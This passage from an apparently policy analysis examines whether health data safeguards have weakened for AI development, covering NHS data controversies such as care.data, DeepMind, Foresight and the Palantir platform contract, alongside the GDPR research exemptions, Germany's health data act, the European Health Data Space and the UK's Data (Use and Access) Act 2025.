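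Cassie Smith, legal director of Health Data Research UK, an institute that promotes research on health records, reaches a similar view in *The legal framework governing access to health data for research in the UK* (2026). Smith argues that people often treat the GDPR as the main barrier when confidentiality law and each organisation's own approval process matter too. Two similar studies can face different requirements because one hospital considers coded data anonymous and another doesn't. Smith and Sudlow both want researchers to have more data, so they have little reason to play down the GDPR's role, which makes their view more persuasive than the same claim from a privacy campaigner.

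Smith also says that none of the proposed reforms require weaker safeguards, which is too generous to them. In Northern Ireland, most research on confidential records still needs the patient's consent, because the authorities never made the regulations that would allow exceptions. Making those regulations would help researchers but take away a right patients now have. The change might be justified. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agrees with NHS England that asking everyone for consent may be impractical, and notes that Australia, Finland, France, Germany and the UK allow data to be used in the public interest without consent, under heightened privacy safeguards. But the change would still erode the written rules, and its supporters should acknowledge that.

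In research across borders, the law may treat a foreign scientist's login to a secure environment in Britain as an international transfer, even though no record leaves the country. The standard contract for such transfers has fixed wording, and some foreign public bodies can't accept terms governed by British law. A contract designed for public research would help. Transfers from the EU to the US became harder in 2020, when the EU's top court ruled that US law did not protect Europeans' data well enough and struck down the Privacy Shield, an agreement that had allowed them. Loosening British rules could make transfers harder too, because data flow freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission finds British protection adequate.

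### Money, computing and trust

A developer with perfect access to records would still need money and computers. By Draghi's figures, the US spent about €44 billion of public money on health research in 2022, and the EU spent about €11 billion. American biotechnology companies raised $62.5 billion in venture capital in 2021 and 2022, while European ones raised $11.2 billion. Three American companies hold 65% of Europe's cloud market. Draghi devoted far more of his report to these shortages than to privacy law, and Bruegel judges that regulation is probably not the main cause of Europe's lag.

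Looser rules could also reduce the supply of data. Sudlow reports that people in the UK overwhelmingly support the use of their records for public benefit but want to be able to refuse some uses, and many are more cautious when organisations might profit. In England, a patient who opts out because of one company's project also withdraws from every other project the opt-out covers. Smith considers lost public confidence the greatest barrier to wider use of health data. That is an expert's judgement, and nobody has measured how much data would be lost by loosening a given rule. Bruegel cites some supporting economic research by Lefouili and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that privacy rules can increase demand, and with it companies' incentive to innovate, when enough users care about privacy.

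The claim that looser safeguards on patients' records would give a country a lead in health AI is therefore unsupported. The GDPR did make data more expensive and probably reduced American investment in European startups, but none of these studies measured health AI or a country that loosened its rules. Quicker approvals and consistent guidance would plausibly help health AI, and most of those changes would leave patients' legal protections as they are. A convincing test would follow the same kind of medical AI in two countries after only one loosened its rules, and would count both the products that reached hospitals and the patients who withdrew their data.

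## Did NHS data deals weaken patients' safeguards?

Patients in England have withdrawn their data in large numbers more than once, usually after the NHS planned to use their records more widely and explained the plan badly. The earliest disputes came before ministers described AI as a race between countries, so they help separate the effect of that language from the usual problems with data projects.

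### Care.data and DeepMind

In 2013 NHS England announced care.data, a programme to copy records from GP surgeries into a national database and link them to hospital records. Planners, researchers and some companies could then apply to use the linked records. The government had already connected patient data with economic growth. In December 2011 David Cameron, then prime minister, launched a strategy for the life sciences industry and proposed that researchers should be able to use patients' data unless the patient refused.

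NHS England told the public about care.data mainly through a leaflet to households, which many people never noticed. In February 2014 newspapers reported that an older NHS body had supplied hospital records to a society of insurance actuaries. NHS England paused the programme that month, and the government closed it in 2016.

The written rules became stronger. The Care Act 2014 limited the purposes for which the national data body could release records. A review by Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian (an independent adviser on the use of patients' data), led to the national data opt-out in 2018. But practice fell short of the rules. In 2015 the national data body admitted that it had not yet acted on requests from about 700,000 patients not to pass on their records.

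In 2015 one hospital trust, the Royal Free London, agreed to give DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that used a standard NHS formula, not AI, to warn doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested sudden kidney damage. The trust treated the transfer as part of patients' care and relied on their implied consent, although the records went back five years and covered people with no sign of kidney trouble.

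In July 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. Patients would not have expected this use of their records, the trust had not told them properly, and it could not justify using so many records to test an app. It had also sent the data before it finished assessing the privacy risks. The ICO did not fine the trust but asked it to sign an undertaking and commission an audit, and doctors kept using Streams. A later claim against Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients failed in the Court of Appeal in 2024 because the patients' circumstances differed too much for a single claim.

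DeepMind was the trust's processor, so the ICO's finding was against the trust. Processor status stops a supplier from using records for its own ends, but it doesn't stop a hospital from handing over too many. Patients lost protection in practice, though the law had not changed, and the regulator's response was mild. The trust seems to have wanted a better tool for its doctors, with no thought of competing with other countries.

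### The GP data plan and the opt-outs of 2021

In May 2021 NHS Digital announced that it would collect coded records from every GP practice in England for planning and research, starting on 1 July. Patients had about six weeks to object. After protests from doctors and campaigners, the government postponed the start to September and then suspended the plan with no new date. It promised not to start collecting data until patients could have their data deleted and researchers were limited to working in a secure environment.

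By then many patients had opted out. The health minister James Frith told MPs in August 2026 that the plan had pushed the national opt-out rate above 5% of the population (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). That is roughly three million people. Frith put the earlier rate below 1%, which looks too low, since more than a million objections from the care.data years carried over into the opt-out in 2018.

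The plan never took effect, so patients lost no protection, but researchers lost data for other projects as well as this one. This is the best British evidence that carelessly loosening safeguards can shrink the supply of records, though it doesn't show whether people disliked the plan itself or the six-week deadline.

### A model trained on 57 million records

In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced a national version of Foresight, an AI model they were training on coded records of about 57 million people in England. It learns from the order of events in each record, such as diagnoses, admissions and vaccinations, much as a language model learns from the order of words. It predicts what is likely to happen to a patient next. The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure data environment, and the model was to stay there.

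The GP records in the training set came from a collection that the NHS had set up in 2020 for research on COVID-19. Within weeks, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted it, and questioned whether a model that could predict many diseases fitted the purpose of the collection. NHS England halted the project. Patients could not have used the national opt-out to refuse, because codes had replaced the identifying details in their records.

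Foresight fits the worry about AI more closely than the earlier cases do. Its security was strong, and no one reported a leak. The weak safeguard was the limit on what the data could be used for, because a general model can count as COVID-19 research if the term is read broadly enough. The doctors' committee learned of the project only after the researchers had started.

### What Palantir may do with the data

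The dispute over the Federated Data Platform has lasted longer and reached Parliament repeatedly. The platform is software that brings data from an organisation's separate systems into one view, so a hospital can see which patients need surgery and which operating theatres are free. According to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for MPs (Powell, 2026), each hospital trust and each integrated care board (a regional planning body) has its own version and is the controller of the data in it. NHS England runs a national version.

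In November 2023 NHS England awarded the Federated Data Platform contract to a consortium led by Palantir, an American data company that also works for the US immigration authorities and the Israeli military. The Health and Social Care Committee's *NHS Federated Data Platform* (2026) puts the contract's value at £330 million over up to seven years. Palantir had already supplied its software to the NHS for £1 during the pandemic, as the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley recalled in an April debate that Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces.

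NHS England's *Contract explainer* describes Palantir as a processor and lists the limits on the company. Palantir may not sell NHS data, even in anonymised form, or use them to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model. The data must stay in the UK, and Palantir staff abroad may not open personal data on the platform. These terms directly address the risk that a supplier will keep hospital records to build its next product.

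The safeguards do not cover everything of value that Palantir can learn. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the product underneath the platform, while the NHS owns the data model, a common set of definitions for things such as beds and appointments. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, told MPs that the supplier would have gained a great deal of knowledge about how the NHS works, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Wrigley said at the same hearing that the contract leaves this know-how with Palantir. That may be a bad deal for taxpayers, but it doesn't reduce patients' confidentiality.

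### Who could see patients' names

Most of the argument about privacy concerns one part of the national platform, the National Data Integration Tenant. NHS bodies send it data that the law requires them to provide, some of it with names and NHS numbers, and NHS England removes the identifiers there before the data move on. The tenant started in 2025 and holds a few data sets, including ones on cancer waiting times and on virtual wards, where hospitals monitor patients at home. NHS England (2025) listed itself as controller, Palantir as processor, and Amazon and Microsoft as subprocessors.

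NHS England's impact assessment for the tenant stated that only NHS England staff could see identifiable records. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on internal papers about a new administrative role that would let outside contractors see those records too (Horton, 2026, *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns*). Nicola Byrne, the current National Data Guardian, and the ICO had both reviewed the assessment. Byrne said on 3 June that she had not known about the contractors.

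Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation, apologised to the Health and Social Care Committee on 16 June. She told MPs that NHS England had made an error in describing who had access, and that the access itself had not changed. Later in the hearing she called it a clarification, and then a mistake in the wording.

In its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, NHS England also apologised and set out how many engineers had access. Three Palantir engineers had administrative access to the tenant, to keep it running around the clock. Another 33 engineers from various suppliers had access only to particular projects. All of them needed security clearance. NHS England rechecked administrative access every three months, audited the logs every month, and promised to reduce supplier access where it safely could.

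If contractors had always had this access, the assessment described a protection that never existed, and patients lost nothing. But Wrigley told the hearing, citing the Financial Times, that NHS England had dropped a rule requiring engineers to get permission for each project. If so, protection did weaken in practice for the three administrators' access. The loss would be narrow, because the other 33 still have project-by-project limits. NHS England's response doesn't settle whether the access changed, because it covers only access as it stood in June.

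The error is serious on either reading because an impact assessment is itself a safeguard, and two watchdogs relied on a false one until a newspaper obtained internal papers. In addition, the team that audits access is part of NHS England, and the National Data Guardian has no power to investigate. However, nobody has produced evidence that an engineer misused a record.

### Whether patients can refuse

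Byrne also wrote in her June statement that the national opt-out did not apply because it covers research and planning, and the platform was then used only to support care. On 28 July the National Data Guardian (2026) removed this passage, saying it went beyond the question of contractor access and might have confused people.

The explanation was hard to reconcile with official descriptions of the platform. Powell lists planning among its uses, by integrated care boards for their local populations and by NHS England for the whole country. In the April debate, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed gave a different explanation, citing reports that opt-outs do not apply because of a legal direction under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. He complained that nobody had published the direction.

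NHS England's *National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT) Federated Data Platform (FDP) product privacy notice* fits this account better, because it describes the tenant as a route for data that NHS bodies must provide by law. The opt-out therefore probably doesn't apply to planning on the national platform, whether or not that planning counts as care, because it has long exempted legally required disclosures and anonymised data. Patients have lost no legal right, but the opt-out protects them less if the NHS does more of its planning through channels it doesn't cover, and officials have not clearly explained this to them.

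About 44,000 people had filed formal objections under the GDPR by the end of September, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026). The GDPR right to object is separate from the national opt-out. It requires the data controller to consider each objection and, in most cases, to stop processing the person's data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. NHS England has promised to respond to the objections.

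Others have opted out. Frith wrote to MPs that there were about 20,000 new opt-outs when the government announced the platform in 2023 and about 60,000 in four months of 2026. The 2026 rise equals only 0.1% of England's population, far below the surge of 2021. Frith attributed the 2026 rise to media interest, but also wrote that mistrust of Palantir could make people less willing to share their data.

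### The call to leave in 2027

NHS England committed to only three years of the contract, from March 2024, with options to extend. MPs call the first decision point, in March 2027, a break clause, but the contract ends then unless the government renews it. Two select committees urged ministers to let it end.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did so on 3 June, mainly because it feared dependence on a few suppliers. It considered Palantir the most concerning example, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*. The Health and Social Care Committee followed in July with a letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *MPs call on NHS to scrap Palantir and its Federated Data Platform*. Its MPs feared that mistrust would stop people sharing their data. They also doubted the benefits, because NHS England had mostly compared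 hospitals before and after they adopted the platform, which can't show that the platform caused the improvement.

Tom Bartlett, who led work on the platform at NHS England, told Computer Weekly that the committee had let a leading opponent sit among its members and had called no outside witness with close knowledge of the platform. His complaint is only partly fair. The opponent, Wrigley, did sit as a guest, but the minister and two senior officials answered more than half of the questions.

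Gill told the committee that the NHS could not choose suppliers by political preference and was not locked in. BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir's NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026) reported that month that the government was already reviewing the contract. The review concluded that replacing Palantir within four months would cause too much disruption, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). Hegarty (2026) of the campaign group Foxglove disputed this in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, pointing out that the contract obliges Palantir to support the service for up to 24 months after termination, so a successor would not have to be ready on the first day.

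On 16 November Frith announced that the contract would run until March 2029. Campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. Good Law Project celebrated the end date in *WIN* (2026), while Hegarty stressed in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026) that Palantir would be paid for two more years. Palantir also welcomed the decision. Stan reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026) that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said that a tender would open in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

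The contract ends in March 2029. A tender that opens in July 2027 would finish two months before then, and one that opens in December 2027 would finish three months after. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, told MPs that moving to a new supplier can take one to three years. The original contract has options to extend it to March 2031, so a late tender would reopen the question of whether to use them.

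Dependence on a supplier affects privacy indirectly, because a controller that can't easily replace its processor has less power to enforce terms such as the ban on training AI. Matt Hennessy, who runs data for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told the committee that organisations with the weakest systems before the platform arrived are most at risk of lock-in. The number at risk may grow before 2029. Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* records the expectation that every trust and care board will join the platform by 2028/29, though officials told MPs that joining is not compulsory.

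### Hospital efficiency or economic growth

Ministers justified the platform on grounds of hospital efficiency. Its official aims are shorter waiting lists, fuller operating theatres, quicker discharges and better planning, and a minister told MPs in April that it could bring up to £2.4 billion in benefits over time. The contract's ban on training AI would also be odd if the deal were meant to feed an AI industry. Competitiveness entered the dispute in 2026, but as an argument against Palantir. The Labour MP Ben Coleman asked Gill whether the chancellor's call to buy British in AI should count against renewal, and Frith wanted the next contract to leave more room for British technology. A British supplier would not by itself protect patients better, since its engineers would need access too.

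Growth is much more prominent in the government's plans for research data. In the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, written for the technology ministry, the technology investor Matt Clifford argued that Britain should make AI and not only buy it. He asked the government to open at least five valuable public data sets to AI researchers and developers through a planned National Data Library. He treated privacy and public trust as conditions on the choice of data sets. The plan set a direction for ministers but gave no developer a legal right to health records.

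In April 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the Health Data Research Service, with up to £600 million from the government and the medical charity Wellcome. Researchers will apply to it for data instead of approaching many separate bodies, which is close to what Sudlow had recommended. The government promised faster medical discoveries and more investment in life sciences. The announcement left the national opt-out in place, and changes to the law came separately, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A single service could improve protection if it replaces copies of records with analysis in a secure environment, but it would weaken protection if pressure to approve requests quickly led to less careful checks.

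The growth documents came with easier access to data, but no safeguards were repealed. The clearest failures of practice happened at a hospital and in a platform that officials justified as a way to improve care. If competition weakened the safeguards in these deals, the effect is hard to find.

### GP records and the single patient record

GP records are the most complete account of most people's health, and ministers promised MPs in 2023 that these records would not be part of the national platform. Campbell (2026), in *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data*, describes a note that a Palantir executive sent to the health minister Zubir Ahmed in February 2026. The executive called the case for joining GP and hospital data "unarguable" and advised Ahmed to get ahead of the controversy. The note is evidence of lobbying, but the promise still stood when Foxglove published the messages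 in November.

The government also has a larger plan, a single patient record that would bring together each person's clinical information. Gill told the committee in June that it was part of the Health Bill. Asked about opt-outs, she said work on data privacy had gone no further than some principles. Thompson said the record was a different technical problem from the platform and that his team would look closely at whether patients should opt in or out. He said Palantir could bid for the work, though Gill hoped a British company would come forward.

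The single patient record could change patients' protection more than the Palantir contract did. If the law obliges GP practices to contribute, they will lose the power to refuse, which Ali, the trainee GP, wants them to keep. With the record, emergency department doctors could see a patient's medicines and allergies at once, which few patients would object to. The bill could set different rules for using the record for planning or for training AI. Greater Manchester already links GP, hospital and social care data, and Hennessy told MPs that it honours patients' opt-outs.

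## How far do the GDPR's research exemptions reach, and have they widened?

The NHS contract forbids Palantir to train AI on patients' records. A company that wants to do so needs its own legal route, which in Europe is usually the GDPR's provisions on scientific research. These provisions contain several exemptions, each of which relaxes one duty and leaves the others in place. Since 2024, Germany, the EU and the UK have changed the law around them.

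The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains how the GDPR's research provisions work together in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. It adopted the guidelines in April 2026 as a draft for consultation.

### One set of scans, step by step

A company in the EU might want to train a model to find early lung cancer, using 200,000 chest scans held by three public hospitals, with a record of which patients later fell ill. The hospitals replace names with codes and keep the key. If the company could still realistically identify some patients, perhaps from a rare condition and a date of death, the scans are personal data for the company as well as the hospitals, and the whole GDPR applies.

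The company first has to show that it is doing research. The GDPR has no binding definition of research, but its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, call for a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB proposes six factors: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to general knowledge and wellbeing, and potential to contribute something new. If a project meets all six, it is treated as research unless someone shows otherwise. A project that misses some can still qualify, but the company has to justify the claim.

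Commercial projects can qualify as research. In the board's examples, a drug company's clinical trial qualifies, and so does the work of an AI start-up that studies bias with a university and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer's analysis of its customers to plan marketing does not. The lung project would resemble the start-up's if the company wrote a research plan, went through ethical review and published how well the model worked. If the company only fed new scans into an existing product and kept the results to itself, the project would have trouble meeting at least two of the factors. A lot of commercial work on medical AI probably falls somewhere between these two cases.

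Once the project counts as research, Article 5(1)(b) presumes that it is compatible with the treatment for which the hospitals made the scans. Neither the hospitals nor the company then has to run the usual compatibility test, which considers factors such as the link between the two purposes and the consequences for patients. The company would need to run the test if it later wanted to use the scans for anything other than research.

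Even when research is compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, the company and the hospitals each need a legal basis. The hospitals can normally rely on a public task that the law gives them. The company can rely on legitimate interest, and the EDPB lets it give research significant weight against patients' interests, even if it hopes to profit. It must still consider what patients would reasonably expect.

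Article 9, the ban on using health data, is the hardest condition, because its research exception, Article 9(2)(j), works only through an EU or national law. If no such law covers the company's project, it will usually need each patient's explicit consent. Patients can consent to cancer research before anyone has designed a study, but not to "scientific research" in general. Researchers have to make up for the vagueness by giving information about each new project and, where needed, having independent oversight. The board describes a network of university hospitals where consent covers five years of treatment records, an ethics committee reviews every project, and staff ask for consent again when a patient returns after the five years. This works well for future patients but is much less useful for 200,000 old scans, since some of the patients will have moved or died.

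The reach of the exemptions therefore depends largely on national law. The EDPB lists statutes in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden that allow the research exception on different terms. Article 9(4) also lets each country add conditions for health and genetic data. A company could need consent to use a set of scans in one country but only a committee's approval to use the same scans in another.

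The hospitals must also tell patients about the project before the reuse begins. The company must tell them too, usually through the hospitals. The GDPR excuses the company from sending individual notices if this would take disproportionate effort, for instance because the collection is huge and the addresses are out of date, but the company should still inform the public. The hospitals have no equivalent exemption in the text because they collected the data themselves. However, the EDPB lets a hospital that has lost touch with patients, and can't find them with reasonable effort, inform them through websites, posters in clinics or patient groups. A hospital can't rely on this if it deleted the contact details on purpose.

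Article 89 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) applies whatever the legal basis. If anonymised data are enough for the research, the company must use them. If not, it should replace names with codes, and it may work with names only where the research strictly requires them. A lung model has to link each scan to a later diagnosis, which codes allow. The company also chooses safeguards to fit the risk, such as a secure environment, a contractual ban on re-identification or ethical review. At this scale, it needs a data protection impact assessment too.

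Patients have less power to refuse the use of their data for research than for other purposes. A hospital can turn down a request to erase a scan if erasure would seriously impair the study, and it can reject an objection if the research is necessary for a public-interest task. Article 89 also allows national law to limit some rights further.

The GDPR's research exemptions are broad on the purposes data can be used for and on for-profit research, but much narrower on Article 9, which restricts the use of health data. A legislature can loosen the rules without amending the GDPR by passing a permissive law under Article 9(2)(j).

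### Germany's health data use act

Germany widened its research exemption in March 2024, when the Gesundheitsdatennutzungsgesetz (health data use act) took effect. Before then, a federal provision allowed research on health data without consent if the researcher's interest clearly outweighed the patient's, but the hospital laws of the sixteen states added their own conditions, and some required consent. Section 6 of the new act lets hospitals and medical practices reuse records from their own patients' care for research, quality assurance and statistics without consent. They must replace identifying details with codes, make the data anonymous as soon as the purpose allows, and tell the public how they use it. They generally may not pass personal data to anyone else.

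The lung company therefore couldn't collect German scans under Section 6. It would need the patients' consent or another law that allows it. Federated learning might fit the rule if the adjustments each hospital sends out reveal nothing about a patient.

The act did more for companies by widening access to a federal research data centre, which holds billing records for more than 70 million people with public health insurance. Previously, only listed types of institution, such as universities and public bodies, could apply to use the records. Eligibility now depends on the purpose, and the permitted purposes include developing medicines and training AI for health care, so drug companies can apply too. Patients in Germany previously had to release their new electronic patient records for research, but under the same reform the records go to the centre unless the patient objects.

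That last change erodes the legal text, because the default moved from no to yes. Section 6 does the same in any state that used to require consent. The act also added protections by banning the use of the centre's data for insurance decisions or advertising and backing researchers' duty of secrecy with criminal penalties. Parliament passed the government's plan in December 2023 with its main elements intact, and the centre opened to applicants in October 2025, too recently to show much about practice. The government's pharmaceutical strategy, published in the same month as the vote, aimed to make Germany more attractive to drug companies, partly through easier access to health data. This is a fairly clear case of competitiveness framing, though ministers also argued that German medicine lagged because nobody could use its data.

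### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, will do something similar for the whole EU. One part lets patients and doctors see records across borders. The other covers secondary use, and requires hospitals, insurers, registries and many companies, but not very small firms, to supply health data to applicants who hold a permit.

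Each country must set up a health data access body to issue the permits. The lung company would state its purpose, the data it needs and its safeguards. Article 53 lists the accepted purposes. One is scientific research, which expressly includes product development and the training and testing of algorithms in medical devices and AI systems. The access body should decide within three months, or six if the case is complex. A permit can last up to ten years, and the body can extend it once.

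The company would work on coded copies of the scans in a secure environment, without access to the key, and could download only results that contain no personal data. A trained model may not meet that condition. The EU's regulators concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because someone may be able to extract details of the people in the training data. The company might therefore have to show that its model doesn't reveal personal data before downloading it.

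Article 54 prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm a person, such as refusing them a job or raising their insurance premium. It also prohibits using the data for advertising or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. Fines for the worst breaches, including attempts to re-identify patients, can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. But a permit issued before a patient opts out stays valid, and opting out has no effect where nobody can identify the patient in a data set. A country may also pass a law that overrides opt-outs for public health bodies and others with public health tasks, if the purpose is important enough and they can't get the data in time by other means. An ordinary company couldn't use that override.

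Whether this weakens consent depends on where the patient lives. According to the EDPB, the regulation supplies the exception to Article 9 that a researcher relying on legitimate interest needs, so a company will no longer have to find a suitable national law or get patients' consent. The regulation's recitals say that countries may not require consent for secondary use under the new system, though they may set stricter rules for genetic data and a few other sensitive kinds. Patients whose country used to require consent will now be included by default, so they lose protection in the legal text.

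Denmark, by contrast, has long let researchers use national registers without asking patients. The regulation will give Danes a right to refuse. It will also give everyone a list of banned uses and require analysis to happen in a secure environment, whereas a company could otherwise hold a copy on its own servers. The regulation therefore weakens consent where patients had it but strengthens control where they didn't. Hospitals are worse off everywhere, because they can't simply refuse to supply data to an applicant they distrust. Care.data is a warning to the health ministries that have to explain the regulation, because an opt-out protects only patients who have heard of it.

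The Commission's first proposal, in May 2022, contained no opt-out from secondary use. The European Parliament and national governments added one during negotiations, so the final law protects patients better than the proposal did. Most of the rules on secondary use will not apply until March 2029, and those for genomic and some other data will not apply until March 2031.

The European Health Data Space had economic aims from the start. The Commission's 2020 data strategy presented common European data spaces as a way to keep the EU competitive, and in 2022 the Commission predicted that the health data space would save about €11 billion over ten years, roughly half of it from better use of data in research and policy. But the Commission proposed it six months before ChatGPT appeared, so the AI race that now dominates speeches can't explain the proposal. An older idea, that Europe was wasting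 a valuable resource, probably explains part of it.

### Britain rewrites its own version

The UK already had the national law that Article 9(2)(j) calls for. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a researcher may use health data without explicit consent under the GDPR if the research is necessary, follows the safeguards and is in the public interest. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept that condition but changed many of the rules around it. Its main research provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

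The new definition of research caused the biggest dispute. The test is now whether a project "can reasonably be described as scientific". Commercial projects can pass it, and it makes no difference who pays for the work. Public health studies count only if they are in the public interest. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted by 258 to 138 to extend the public interest requirement to all scientific research, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). The Commons removed that extension. The Lords then proposed a definition based on the Frascati manual, the OECD's standard guide to measuring research. It would have required work that increases "the stock of knowledge", according to UK Parliament's list of amendments, but it isn't in the Act either.

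Viscount Colville, who led the campaign, feared that AI companies would call product development research and reuse people's data without consent. He cited Meta, which had planned to train its Llama model on British users' posts until the ICO intervened, and said that more than 14 leading law firms had described the government's wording as looser or broader than the old rule. He also doubted that complaints to the ICO would help, because it was dealing with only 12% of them within 90 days, against a target of 80%, and a model would have absorbed the data by then. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, replied that nothing would become research that wasn't research already, and that the word "reasonably" made the test tighter. He argued that a stricter definition would burden researchers with bureaucracy and discourage curiosity-driven work. Westminster Brief's copy of the debate records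 the exchange, and PL&B's *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models* identifies Vallance as the minister.

Colville's worry is weaker for health data. A company that trains on identifiable scans must still satisfy the 2018 Act's public interest condition, however research is defined. It is also bound by the duty of confidentiality, which for NHS records means getting consent or Section 251 approval. The wide definition matters more for ordinary personal data, such as the social media posts in Colville's example.

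How far the research exemption reaches in the UK depends partly on the regulator. The ICO published draft criteria, *What is research related processing?* (2026), in February, and its consultation closed in May. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework*, reports that the draft counts the reuse of clinical trial data as research and that the ICO expects researchers to aim for a meaningful improvement in science or technology. That expectation would exclude the weakest claims to be doing research, though guidance is easier to change than an Act.

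The Act changes the consent rules only modestly. It accepts consent to an area of research if researchers cannot yet fully specify the purpose, the request meets recognised ethical standards, and patients can agree to only part of the research where the project allows it. This mostly makes binding what the GDPR's recitals already suggested, and it comes close to the EDPB's view of EU law.

Patients lose more from the change to the notice rules. According to the Act's explanatory notes, an organisation that collected data directly from people no longer has to tell them individually about a new research use if that would take disproportionate effort, but it must publish the information. In the scan example, British hospitals could post a page on their websites, while EU hospitals would first have to make a reasonable attempt to find each patient. Most patients will never look at the page, so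 they won't know about the project and can't object to it. This erodes the protection in the legal text, but only to a limited extent, because the exemption covers only research and similar work that follows the statutory safeguards.

Some of the Act narrows the research exemptions. If an organisation relied on consent to collect data, research no longer automatically counts as a compatible reuse. A company whose sleep app collected readings with users' consent would normally have to ask them again before using the readings to train a diagnostic model. The EU text has no such explicit rule, although the EDPB says a new project may need new consent if it goes beyond what people originally agreed to.

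Section 86 of the Act replaces Article 89 with a new chapter on safeguards. Researchers may use personal data only if they couldn't achieve their purpose otherwise. They may not do anything likely to cause a person substantial damage or distress, and they may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person unless the project is approved medical research. They must also take measures to limit the data they use, such as replacing names with codes. Much of this was already in the 2018 Act. Ministers can add detail by regulation but can't alter these core requirements.

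Other ministerial powers deserved more attention. Ministers can add new kinds of data to the special category list but can't remove health data from it. They can also add to a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible, if they consider this necessary for one of several public objectives, including an important economic or financial interest of the UK. A future government could therefore try to add commercial AI training on economic grounds. Both Houses would have to approve the change and could not amend it. This alone wouldn't open hospital records, because health data would still need an exception to the Article 9 ban, but it would remove the need to show that AI training is compatible with the purpose the data was collected for.

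The Act is milder than the previous government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data, a change that could have taken some coded records out of the law entirely. That bill lapsed with the 2024 election. At the Lords' second reading of the new government's bill that November, a minister said it had dropped measures that put protections at risk (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, 2024).

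The government promoted the bill in terms of economic competitiveness. A minister told the Commons that its purpose was to harness data for economic growth, better public services and modern government, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. In its press release, *New data laws will make life easier for British people*, the government promised £10 billion for the economy over ten years. On the research clause itself, Vallance mainly argued about paperwork. He came closest to a competitiveness argument when he warned of damage to "our world-leading research", but he named no developer that would leave. It is too early to tell whether hospitals will use the notice exemption to reuse records without telling patients, because the rules have applied only since February 2026.

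### What the EU's adequacy decision allows

Britain has to consider the EU when it loosens its rules, because the free flow of data from the EU depends on the Commission's adequacy decision. In December 2025 the Commission renewed that decision until December 2031. The test requires protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, not identical rules, which is why the notice exemption and the new definition of research didn't prevent renewal. Parliament had passed the Act six months earlier, so the Commission knew about both changes when it renewed the decision.

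The Commission can suspend or withdraw the decision if British data protection weakens too much, and the EU's top court can strike it down, as it did with the Privacy Shield. British hospitals and universities would then need contracts or other safeguards to receive data that now arrive without them. This is close to Vogel's California effect. The fate of the earlier bill fits that account, but governments change and bills lapse for many reasons, and ministers also had domestic critics to satisfy.

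The limit is loose in places because the Commission judges British law as a whole. A single small loss of protection, like the one on notice, is unlikely to make Britain lose its adequacy decision. Several together might, but someone would have to assess their combined effect. In October 2025 the EU's regulators asked the Commission to monitor the powers that let British ministers change data rules by regulation, since those changes get less scrutiny than an Act.

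Adequacy also ties Britain to an EU standard that can change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, as part of a wider plan to simplify the EU's digital laws. If the EU loosens its rules, Britain could do the same without putting its adequacy decision at risk.

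## What became of the EU plan to loosen the GDPR for AI?

The new definition of research was one part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. One half, which amends the AI Act, took effect in July 2026. The other half, the Data Omnibus, is not yet law. It would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and several laws on data sharing.

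The Data Omnibus needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. Each settles its own position, and then the two negotiate a final text. The Council agreed its position, called a mandate, on 21 October 2026, but Parliament has not yet adopted one. The government holding the Council's rotating presidency writes the Council's drafts. Cyprus held the presidency until the end of June, and Ireland has held it since.

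### The official reasons

The Commission justified broader use of personal data by "the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness", according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, describes the package as a response to "the competitiveness challenge of the Union". When governments reached their agreement in October, Ireland's European affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

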